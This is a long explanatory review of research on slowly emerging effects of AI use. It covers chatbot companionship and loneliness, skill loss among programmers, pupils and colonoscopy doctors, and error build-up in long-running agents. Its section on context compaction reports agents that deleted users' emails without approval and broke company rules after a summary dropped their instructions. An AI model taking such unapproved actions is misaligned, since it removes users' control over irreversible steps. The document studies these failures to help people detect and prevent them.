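Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found a similarly small effect by taking chatbots away. Their 625 American participants already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI sites. Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard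 deviations less lonely and saw more people in person. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants displace many such small exchanges, even for people who never look to AI for company. Consistent with this, an exploratory analysis found that people who were socialising more after one week tended to be less lonely after two.

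Some of the effects took time to appear. The gap in daily socialising widened throughout the two weeks. A fortnight after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, and the people who had stopped for two weeks also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. Neither of those last two differences had been significant when the ban ended, so a study that finished on that day would have missed them. (People in the two-week group also said that they were still using AI less, which may be part of the reason.)

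Stopping helped most among people who had held their ChatGPT accounts longest, while the time they spent on AI each day made no difference to the benefit. If this result holds up, months of use matter more than minutes a day, and a four-week trial with light use could easily miss the effect. But people chose when to join ChatGPT, and those who signed up in its first year may differ from later users in age, job or temperament.

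The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who complied for two weeks earned $80, while those who complied for one day earned less than $6. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey. The researchers also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. Finally, the effect of stopping may not be the reverse of the effect of starting, so the trial doesn't show when, or whether, using AI had affected participants' well-being.

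### A year of companion use

Two groups of researchers have followed users for about a year, and both studies are correlational. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. When people's social use of chatbots increased, their loneliness, measured by a single question about emotional isolation, tended to increase afterwards. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt. The evidence that chatbots deepen loneliness over a year therefore depends on the measure used. In *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that "turning to AI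 for companionship" may "potentially exacerbate feelings of loneliness".

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who had used the service intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more a year later. Users who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person.

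The study can't establish whether chatbot use or lower well-being came first. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so a low mood could have led someone both to stay at home and to chat more. Involvement with chatbots at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later once the researchers had accounted for later use. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from the second survey, mostly because they had left the website where the team recruited them. The heaviest users were less likely to return and unhappier people were more likely to, so the 439 who returned may not represent the rest. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't show what happened to the people who didn't return.

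In a one-off survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, found that more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. Only 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using the service, yet 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". A company that asked users only for their main reason would therefore miss many who see the chatbot as a companion.

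### Evidence that chatbots help

Chatbots built to support well-being have produced some benefits over weeks. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to an app called Flourish or a waiting list. The app's chatbot holds short conversations and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting someone. Over six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings and a greater sense of belonging than those on the waiting list, and their loneliness fell faster. The differences were small, and depression, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups.

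A waiting list is a weak comparison because some of the benefit may come from getting something new and knowing it is supposed to help. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. Still, this is randomised evidence of benefit from an app whose chatbot encourages users to connect with other people, which the researchers suspect is part of why it reduced loneliness.

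The Ash study also reports that over four weeks its 1,284 users became slightly more satisfied with their lives and relationships and slept better. Their belief that they had special abilities did not grow, which is mildly reassuring because delusional spirals can become grandiose. But the study had no comparison group, and people often seek help when they feel at their worst, so many would have improved anyway. Several of the researchers also work for the company, and the analysis covered only people who answered the questionnaire again at week four.

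*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that companion apps can also relieve loneliness. This is compatible with the less favourable results from the year-long surveys, because conversations that comfort someone each evening can, over a year, take up time they would have spent with friends.

### Attachment or addiction?

Researchers disagree about whether strong attachment to a chatbot counts as addiction. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments in which users reported recognised signs of behavioural addiction, such as constant preoccupation and failed attempts to quit. Such posts can't show how common these experiences are.

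Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, cites one definition of AI addiction as an excessive attachment that is hard to give up, which makes attachment part of addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that some questionnaires may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. A programmer who can't finish her work without an AI assistant and a widower who can't sleep without talking to one could get similar scores.

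The trials give little support to the stronger claim that chatbots are addictive. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who replied had kept using Replika, while 40 of the 65 word-game players had kept playing. In an earlier five-week study that they summarise, people who talked to a chatbot daily became more attached to it but not more dependent. Kirk and colleagues point out that a stronger dose of a drug typically deepens dependence, whereas their warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. They think displacement may be a better description than addiction, with chatbot use crowding out sleep, exercise or friends. However, these trials mostly recruited ordinary volunteers for a few minutes of chat a day, so they are poorly suited to finding the few people who would become unable to stop.

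### What a year of follow-up could miss

| Study | People and length | What chance decided | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, 4 weeks; 1,506 others had one conversation | Warmth of the chatbot, topic, memory | Engagement advantage of warm versions fell from 11 points to 4; separation distress rose; no gain in psychosocial health |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Text or voice, topic | Mixed effects of voice; heavier users were lonelier (correlational) |
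| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 3 weeks | Companion chatbot or word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students, 6 weeks | App or waiting list | Small gains in positive feelings and belonging |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, 2 weeks, then a survey 2 weeks later | 14 days or 1 day without AI | Slightly less loneliness after 14 days without AI |
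| Van Swearingen and colleagues | 1,284 Ash users, 4 weeks | Nothing | Small improvements, with no comparison group |
| Folk and Dunn | More than 2,000 adults, 12 months | Nothing | More chatbot use predicted loneliness on one measure but not on another |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of them again after about 12 months | Nothing | More involvement with chatbots went with lower well-being |

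The longest follow-up in these studies is about a year, and the longest randomised use is six weeks. The follow-up period slightly understates people's exposure, since half of the Character.AI users had already used the service for more than a year when they joined the study. But nobody had measured their well-being before they began using it, so any early change went unrecorded.

Some harms could take longer than a year to develop. Suppose a man begins to spend his evenings with a chatbot and sees his friends once a month instead of every week. He may feel no lonelier for the first two years. If he then loses his job and finds that he has nobody to call, the harm will have been building up all along, even though he would have reported being content on a questionnaire at 12 months.

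These studies also leave out teenagers, because they recruited adults. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. If growing up with one changes how people make friends or choose partners, the full effect won't be measurable until those teenagers are in their twenties. By then it may be hard to find a comparison group. Zhao and colleagues expect experiments on first-time users to become harder as the number of people who have never used AI shrinks, which would leave experiments where people stop using AI as one of the few ways to measure cause and effect.

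Attachment may also cause no visible harm until something disrupts it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, distress rose mainly in the week when people were about to lose the chatbot. Outside a trial, the company decides when people lose a chatbot, by retiring the model or changing its personality. Someone could be happily attached to a companion for three years, show no harm in surveys, and then be hurt when the company shuts it down.

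## How long do skill loss and other slow human changes take to show?

A skill can also fade unnoticed. A doctor who relies on software to spot growths in the bowel will see nothing wrong while it is running, and her patients may do better because of it. The loss appears only when she works without the software, after her own ability to spot growths has had time to decline.

Skill loss and similar harms take time to develop, and until then there is no harm to find. The wait depends on how fast people forget, form habits, learn and grow up, which faster computers do not change.

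The minimum time for a harm to show varies widely. If someone fails to learn something because an AI did it for her, a test can show that the same afternoon. Losing a skill she already has should take months or longer, and a change in how a child's abilities develop could take years to become clear.

### What an hour with an AI assistant can show

In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin, two researchers working with Anthropic, published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment on how programmers learn. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. They randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant that could write the complete answer if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

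The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives 17%. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for such a short exposure. The AI group was not significantly faster. The biggest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise AI-written code. The people without AI probably did better on these questions because they had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

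Results seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. The four participants who had it write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more.

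Other short experiments had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that after 10 to 15 minutes of AI help, people did worse on their own and gave up sooner, particularly if they had used the AI to get direct answers. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who asked for help did worse in the last phase, although people who were struggling may have been the most likely to ask.

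Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It covered nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils who practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without one, but scored 17% worse on a later test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints but not answers solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as pupils who had practised alone.

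The harm therefore depends on the design of the tool, and a developer can find it quickly. But none of these experiments shows what happens next. A programmer who did badly on the Trio quiz might catch up after a month of using the library, or keep delegating and fall further behind. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found that the length of a trial made no significant difference to the effect of AI on students' learning. This is only weak evidence against a harm that grows with time, because it comes from comparing different trials on different students.

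Longer trials would also be hard to run because some participants would have to avoid AI throughout. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the second, despite stricter instructions. The researchers had to change recruitment platform and use screen recordings to get a clean comparison over one hour, and keeping programmers away from AI for a year would be much harder.

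### Do experienced doctors lose a skill they already have?

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a learner's existing skill through sustained disuse. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Doctors judge one another by their detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

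In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres that adopted AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

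But Poland also suspended its national screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The patients also differed between the two periods. The researchers still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex, but the reason for referral was missing from the records of more than a third of patients. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises other published objections, including that the number of advanced growths found per examination did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

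Even with the software switched on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had it. The difference could be chance. Still, a change in the patients or the pace of work would have lowered the later detection rates both with and without the software, whereas deskilling explains the 25.3% only if the software failed to make up for the skill the doctors had lost.

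In June 2026 a Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 mm, which a doctor can record without waiting for a laboratory to confirm that they are adenomas.

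| Doctors | Found at least one growth before AI | Found at least one growth later, without AI | When the later examinations took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While doctors used AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the AI was removed |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the AI was removed |

The rise among the less experienced doctors almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start did only 56 of that group's 476 final examinations. For the experienced doctors, the data were consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study's central estimate was a 31% fall, so the Norwegian result counts against a lasting loss of that size, though a smaller one remains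 possible. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, and if they largely ignored it, it is unlikely to have weakened their skills.

The timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work. The experienced Norwegians did their final examinations an average of about four months after the ones with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without help, which would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. A doctor with 27 years' practice is unlikely to forget within three months what adenomas look like, but she could easily get used to having AI point them out.

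If so, a bad habit of attention can show in three months or less, and nobody has yet found how soon true forgetting can. A three-year study in Japan, described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), found no decline either. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations with and without AI. In unaided examinations, the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

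In all three countries, doctors still did some examinations without the software, which probably helped preserve their skill. If a hospital used the software for every patient, its doctors would lose that practice, and the hospital would have no unaided examinations from which to tell whether they were getting worse.

### Children and skills they have not yet acquired

Researchers can look for skill loss in an experienced doctor by comparing current and earlier detection rates. A seven-year-old who lets a chatbot answer her reading questions has no earlier score for skills she hasn't developed yet, so researchers have to compare her with similar children who did the work themselves. They may also have to wait until school demands the skill. She could do fine at eight, when the questions are short, and struggle at fourteen, when she has to follow an argument through a long chapter and has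 had little practice.

The Turkish trial measured pupils' maths within a single term, so it can't show whether a small gap in algebra at fifteen widens or closes by eighteen. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* argues that younger pupils are at particular risk because they are still learning to monitor their own understanding and may not question what a chatbot tells them. The argument is reasonable, but the paper offers no measurements to support it. A patient tutor available at any hour might also help a struggling reader more than it harmed her.

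### Early markers, and the heart drugs that improved one

Waiting ten years for each answer is impractical, so researchers look for an early marker, which they can measure now in place of a later outcome. For a marker to work, people who score worse on it must go on to have worse outcomes, and changing the marker must change the outcome. Researchers often check the first condition and assume the second holds.

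The standard warning comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, damaged muscle often produces extra heartbeats, which can turn into a fatal rhythm, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains. Drugs such as flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to save lives. To test this, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, randomly assigned 1,498 heart attack survivors to flecainide, a similar drug called encainide, or a placebo, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs suppressed the extra beats. But in 1989 an interim analysis showed that more patients were dying on the drugs than on the placebo, and doctors stopped giving the drugs to trial patients. A follow-up trial of a third drug ended in 1992 for the same reason.

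The number of extra heartbeats can help predict who will die, because a badly damaged heart produces more of them. But the drugs removed the extra beats without repairing the heart, and they could also make a dangerous rhythm more lethal.

A smaller trial of another such drug, lorcainide, shows that a marker can look good while patients are dying. In the sixth week, 2 of the 24 patients on the drug who could still be measured had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But according to the reanalysis in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, 9 of the 48 people who started on the drug had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo, and the marker no longer included them. Surveys of chatbot users have a milder version of this problem when the people who fare worst stop answering.

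Success on practice problems is an unreliable marker of learning with AI. The Turkish pupils with the hint-giving chatbot solved more than twice as many practice problems as pupils without AI but, judging by the test, learned no more. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot also did better in practice but learned less. A company that tracked only correct practice answers would have called both products a success. People's own estimates of their learning are also unreliable. The Turkish pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, although Shen and Tamkin's programmers with AI rated their learning lower than those without it. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm chatbots showed that users' first impressions are unreliable too.

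A better candidate marker is a test taken without AI soon after using it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who were shown what their recent use of an AI assistant meant for their own practice scored close to a no-AI group on a later unaided test. So this kind of feedback can raise scores, but the improvement may not last, because someone might work carefully while the feedback is on the screen and go back to pasting in answers the following week.

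Only a long follow-up can settle whether an unaided test today predicts competence two years later, and whether raising the test score also raises that later competence. Once researchers have done at least one such follow-up, the test can save time on later products, provided they resemble the one on which it was checked. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that doctors overextended the result of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to patients with quite different heart conditions. A test checked on people who ask a chatbot questions may likewise mislead researchers about people who hand whole projects to an agent.

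Even the adenoma detection rate has been only partly checked. Doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, which meets the first condition. But many of the extra growths AI finds are very small, and no randomised trial has yet shown that finding them with AI prevents cancer, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. A conference abstract covered by HMP Global Learning Network reports that 0.11% of patients developed cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. This is encouraging, but other aspects of patients' care may have changed between the two periods, and the comparison required three years of follow-up.

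### How much of the wait is really fixed?

Researchers can often skip part of the wait by studying people who have already used AI for years, some since late 2022. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looks in their practice records for a pattern linked to AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those connected with elite contests. Among newer users who reached a major university contest that bans AI, those whose records shifted more towards the pattern tended to do better there. The researchers think the contests may select people who use AI to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practising.

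This paper covers years of evidence, but it has the usual weakness that people chose how to use AI. A student who was losing interest in programming might have both let the AI do more and improved more slowly.

Natural experiments can shorten the wait. In these, similar people happen to get different exposures without researchers arranging it. If one town's schools blocked chatbots in 2023 and a similar town nearby allowed them, a researcher in 2026 could compare pupils' results in exams taken without AI and learn about the effects of three years of exposure within weeks. The comparison fails if something else made the towns differ in those years, a problem that the suspension of screening caused in Poland.

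Such comparisons require a measurement of unaided skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the usage data companies collect cover very many people but don't show whether anyone is learning, while controlled trials measure learning in too few people. A hospital that kept one day a month free of AI, or a school that set one exam a year without it, would produce a record of unaided skill with little extra effort.

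More intense exposure might also reveal some harms sooner. If doctors used the software for every examination instead of half of them, a lapse in attention might show in weeks. This works less well for forgetting, which needs time without practice. It also can't make children grow up faster, so harms that emerge as they develop would still take years to show.

Nobody can shorten the first full wait to see the effects of a new kind of exposure. Children who were seven when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 will not turn eighteen until around 2033, and by then seven-year-olds will be using different tools.

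## How do errors accumulate in agents that run for months?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as email or a code editor. Its errors build up with the number of steps it takes and with what it stores between them. Because an agent can take thousands of steps in a day, its errors can build up faster than people lose skills, which takes as long as forgetting or growing up. Most of the evidence therefore comes from short experiments that reproduce one part of a long run. Only a few records describe agents that worked for a month or more.

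### How an agent keeps working past its memory limit

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window, and it commonly ranges from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent fills the window quickly because every email it opens and every result it gets back adds text. When the window is nearly full, the software around the agent has a model write a summary, removes the older text and lets the agent continue from the summary, a process called compaction.

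Agents that work for weeks store information outside the context window. They may keep notes, records of past tasks and the user's preferences. They may also keep rules and skills, which are general lessons the model writes down after a task, such as "check the stock level before ordering". The agent behaves differently a month later because it reads different text, even though the underlying model stays the same.

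Suppose an agent pays a firm's invoices. In March it works out that one supplier quotes prices without tax, and writes this down. By June, compaction has removed the conversation where it learned this, but the agent still reads the note and adds the tax. If the supplier started including tax in May, the agent overpays that supplier's invoices until somebody corrects the note.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, points out that a developer can check an agent's safety one task at a time only if the agent starts each task afresh. When an agent carries information forward, a summary from months ago may override newer evidence, and a saved password may keep granting access long after the user meant to withdraw it. The survey found that researchers have focused more on how agents store and retrieve information than on how to correct or delete it.

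### The arithmetic of small errors

An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of finishing 1,000 steps without an error. Over 10,000 steps, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. On this calculation, an agent that runs for months is almost certain to fail.

But the calculation doesn't account for corrections, and agents can notice some of their errors, for example when a program they wrote crashes. If an agent catches and repairs 99 of every 100 errors, it leaves one uncorrected error per 100,000 steps on average. It has a 99% chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an uncorrected error, and a 37% chance of finishing 100,000.

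Real agents recover from some errors, but far fewer than 99% of them. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested agents on text-based simulations of household chores, online shopping and science experiments. A basic agent succeeded in 41% of tasks on average. An agent that also wrote down why an attempt had failed, and used that explanation later, succeeded in 53%.

The calculation overestimates the risk for agents that correct themselves, but underestimates the risk from errors that an agent stores. Unlike an ordinary slip, which affects one step, an error written into a note affects every later step that relies on the note. The agent may not catch the error, because it checks its work against the same note.

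How far errors accumulate depends on how long false notes survive. If an agent writes one false note every ten days and someone deletes each one after 30 days on average, it will have about three at any time, however long it runs. If nobody deletes them, it will have about 36 after a year.

Researchers often call this gradual departure "drift". *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper, distinguishes semantic drift, in which repeated summarising distorts facts, from procedural drift, in which an agent reinforces a poor way of working.

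### Rules, preferences and facts that go wrong in storage

Stored rules should help an agent because it doesn't have to work out the same lesson twice. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared agents that stored the rules they wrote with agents that wrote guidance for a single task and discarded it afterward. Both kinds kept records of their past tasks. After ten rounds of learning, the agents attempted tasks they had not trained on.

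| Model and task | Success when the agent discarded its rules | Success when it stored them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing rules was harmful in all four cases, and much more so for the weaker model. One likely reason is that a rule drawn from one task may depend on conditions that are missing from the next.

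Wang, Panaganti and Zhou also propose that a bad rule can come back after somebody deletes it, which they call error reproduction. For example, a shopping agent might get lucky once and write the rule "choose the first search result". After it follows the rule for ten tasks, its records show ten purchases of first results. If its owner then deletes the rule, a model that later reads those records to extract lessons may write the same rule again.

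The evidence for this loop is much weaker than the evidence that storing rules does harm. The researchers flagged a rule as harmful if the agent did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where it had retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from records made while a flagged rule was in use. The largest difference in flag rates was 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly when tasks are hard, which would make both the old rule and the new one look harmful. The researchers describe the result as an association and could not report how many rules were in each group.

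In a more controlled test on 30 tasks, an agent succeeded 23% of the time with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. It completed about one fewer task with the wrong rules than with none. The test ended there, so it can't show whether the error would have reappeared in new rules. But the result suggests that a single wrong rule may do too little damage for anyone to notice quickly.

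Accurate memories can also lead an agent to make errors. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's private habits, then a professional task to which those habits should have been irrelevant. In one scenario, the agent remembers that the user likes to skim novels. When asked to merge a large product catalogue, it may then choose a "quick" data check instead of a "comprehensive" one.

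The researchers wrote 105 such scenarios and tested eight models. For each scenario, they listed the settings that mattered and counted how many the models changed for the worse. The models worsened 38% to 83% of these settings when their memories expressed a trait such as impatience or thrift, and 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral.

These are worst-case figures, because the researchers revised each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible in one model, GPT-5.2. Most of the other models still drifted more than GPT-5.2. Some of the effect came from shared wording, such as the word "quick" appearing in both the memory and the tool's settings. When the researchers removed the overlap, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. Common memory software can worsen the drift by dropping context, so that a remark about novels becomes a general preference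 for speed.

Dabas and colleagues also scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as having settings of this kind. They induced drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tested and in 3 of 50 unflagged ones. One flagged setting controls whether a code project is private or public.

A new agent has no stored preferences, so a test on its first day would not detect this problem. After six months it may have hundreds, and even a small share of harmful ones can produce nearly the full effect. Even then, no harm occurs until the agent gets a task where one of the harmful preferences matters.

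Agents can make mistakes when facts change. Suppose a conference moves from 12 May to 19 May, and the agent corrects the date in its notes but still books the train for 11 May. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, call this state drift, meaning that the agent has the relevant fact in front of it but acts on an out-of-date or incomplete version. They gave a model 306 questions about past conversations, along with every fact it needed. It got 36 wrong, and two judge models agreed that 16 of those failures were state drift, which is 44% of the failures and 5% of all the questions. Human reviewers attributed fewer failures to drift, so both percentages are upper estimates.

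Fan and colleagues then wrote 234 scripted conversations in which facts change over many sessions. A system that marked replaced facts as out of date, and flagged everything that depended on them, answered 36.3% of the final questions correctly. The best existing method they tried with the same model answered 20.5%. They deliberately put traps in the scripts, so the low scores don't indicate how often agents fail in ordinary work. The shorter conversations ran to only about 3,000 tokens, a few pages of text, so state drift requires only enough revisions to the facts, not a full context window or a long run.

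### Instructions that a summary leaves out

Compaction can also remove an instruction that still applies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act without the user's approval. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Once the text passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it and the user sent a message such as "continue". The agent then deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

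The same team inserted standing instructions into long conversations, tool-using sessions and research tasks, then tested whether various summarising methods kept them. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions. In the tool-using sessions, some methods kept around 90% when they compressed 10,000 tokens, but far fewer at 100,000. Copying the instructions into a separate list before summarising preserved more than 90%.

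*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same problem in tests of seven models. The agents had rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. None of them broke a rule while it was still in their context, but after one compaction they did so in 30% of trials. The rate ranged from 0% for one model to 59% for two others. In 81 trials that judge models checked, agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but broke 40% of those it left out.

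The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. An agent using GLM-5.1 broke 7% of company-specific rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Chen cut the word limit for his summaries from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%.

Compaction raised violations of rules specific to one organisation by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6. A model's training makes it likely to refuse requests that break general norms even without an instruction, but it can learn that a particular firm requires approval for purchases above $100 only from the text in its context window. Chen eliminated violations in his main test by putting the rules back after every compaction, which took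 about 47 tokens.

An agent that runs for months goes through many compactions, so testing it on one is a mild test. If every summary had a 99% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would have a 40% chance of surviving 90 summaries. At 95% per summary, the chance would be 1%. These estimates may be too pessimistic because they assume that the risk is independent for each summary, whereas a rule stated clearly in one summary should be more likely to survive the next.

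*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) is more reassuring. For two models with million-token windows, performance on long tasks barely changed whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. This is consistent with the other findings, because a summary can include everything the agent needs to finish a job and still omit a rule about how to do it. A company that tracked only completed tasks would not notice the omission.

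OpenAI found a related weakness in the long-running model whose internal use it paused in 2026. The company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training the model to remember them kept it within its instructions for longer.

### What longer runs have shown

Standard tests reveal little about how agents perform over months. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task an agent can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. Sixteen hours is two working days, while eight months of full-time work is about 1,300 hours.

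*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) is one of the few detailed records of an agent used for months. It covers eight months of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a simulation program that grew to 633,446 lines. The agent worked under Helwig's direction in one continuous series of sessions, and he approved its decisions.

Early on, in three sessions in a row, the agent proposed building a part of the program that already existed but was not in use, even though the design documents were in its context each time. The proposals stopped after Helwig made the agent consult a list of existing parts and added automatic warnings against rebuilding them, though he can't tell which change worked. At first, one type of warning appeared on roughly four in five prompts where the agent was about to build or decide something, so often that a reader would learn to skip it.

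From July, Helwig logged every run of the small programs that save and fetch the agent's memories. Of 78,933 runs, 85 failed, a success rate of 99.9%. At that rate, at least one failure was practically certain over so many runs, but the project carried on. Helwig fixed the causes of most of the failures, and as a result 84 occurred in the first three weeks and only one in the following six weeks.

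These were faults such as text that the software could not decode, and the count excludes errors in the memories' content. A review step provides some evidence about content. The system proposed 340 past decisions and dead ends for the agent to remember, and the review, done mostly by the agent and checked in batches by Helwig, kept 106. An agent that stored everything would also have kept the other 234.

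Helwig reports on a single project with no comparison group. The system is his own, and the agent helped run it and draft the paper. Still, the record suggests that errors need not grow over time if someone detects them and removes their causes.

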